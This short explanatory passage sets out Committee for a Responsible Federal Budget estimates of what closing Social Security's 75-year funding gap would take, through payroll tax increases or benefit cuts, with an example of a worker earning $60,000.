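The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget calculates that closing Social Security's 75-year funding gap through the payroll tax alone would require an immediate increase of 4.25 percentage points. For a worker earning $60,000, that is $2,550 a year, split with her employer. Closing the gap by cutting everyone's benefits would require a 25 per cent cut now or a 29 per cent cut in 2034. By then, even eliminating all benefits for new retirees would not be enough on its own. A worker who is 50 now will be 58 in 2034, with about nine years left to save.
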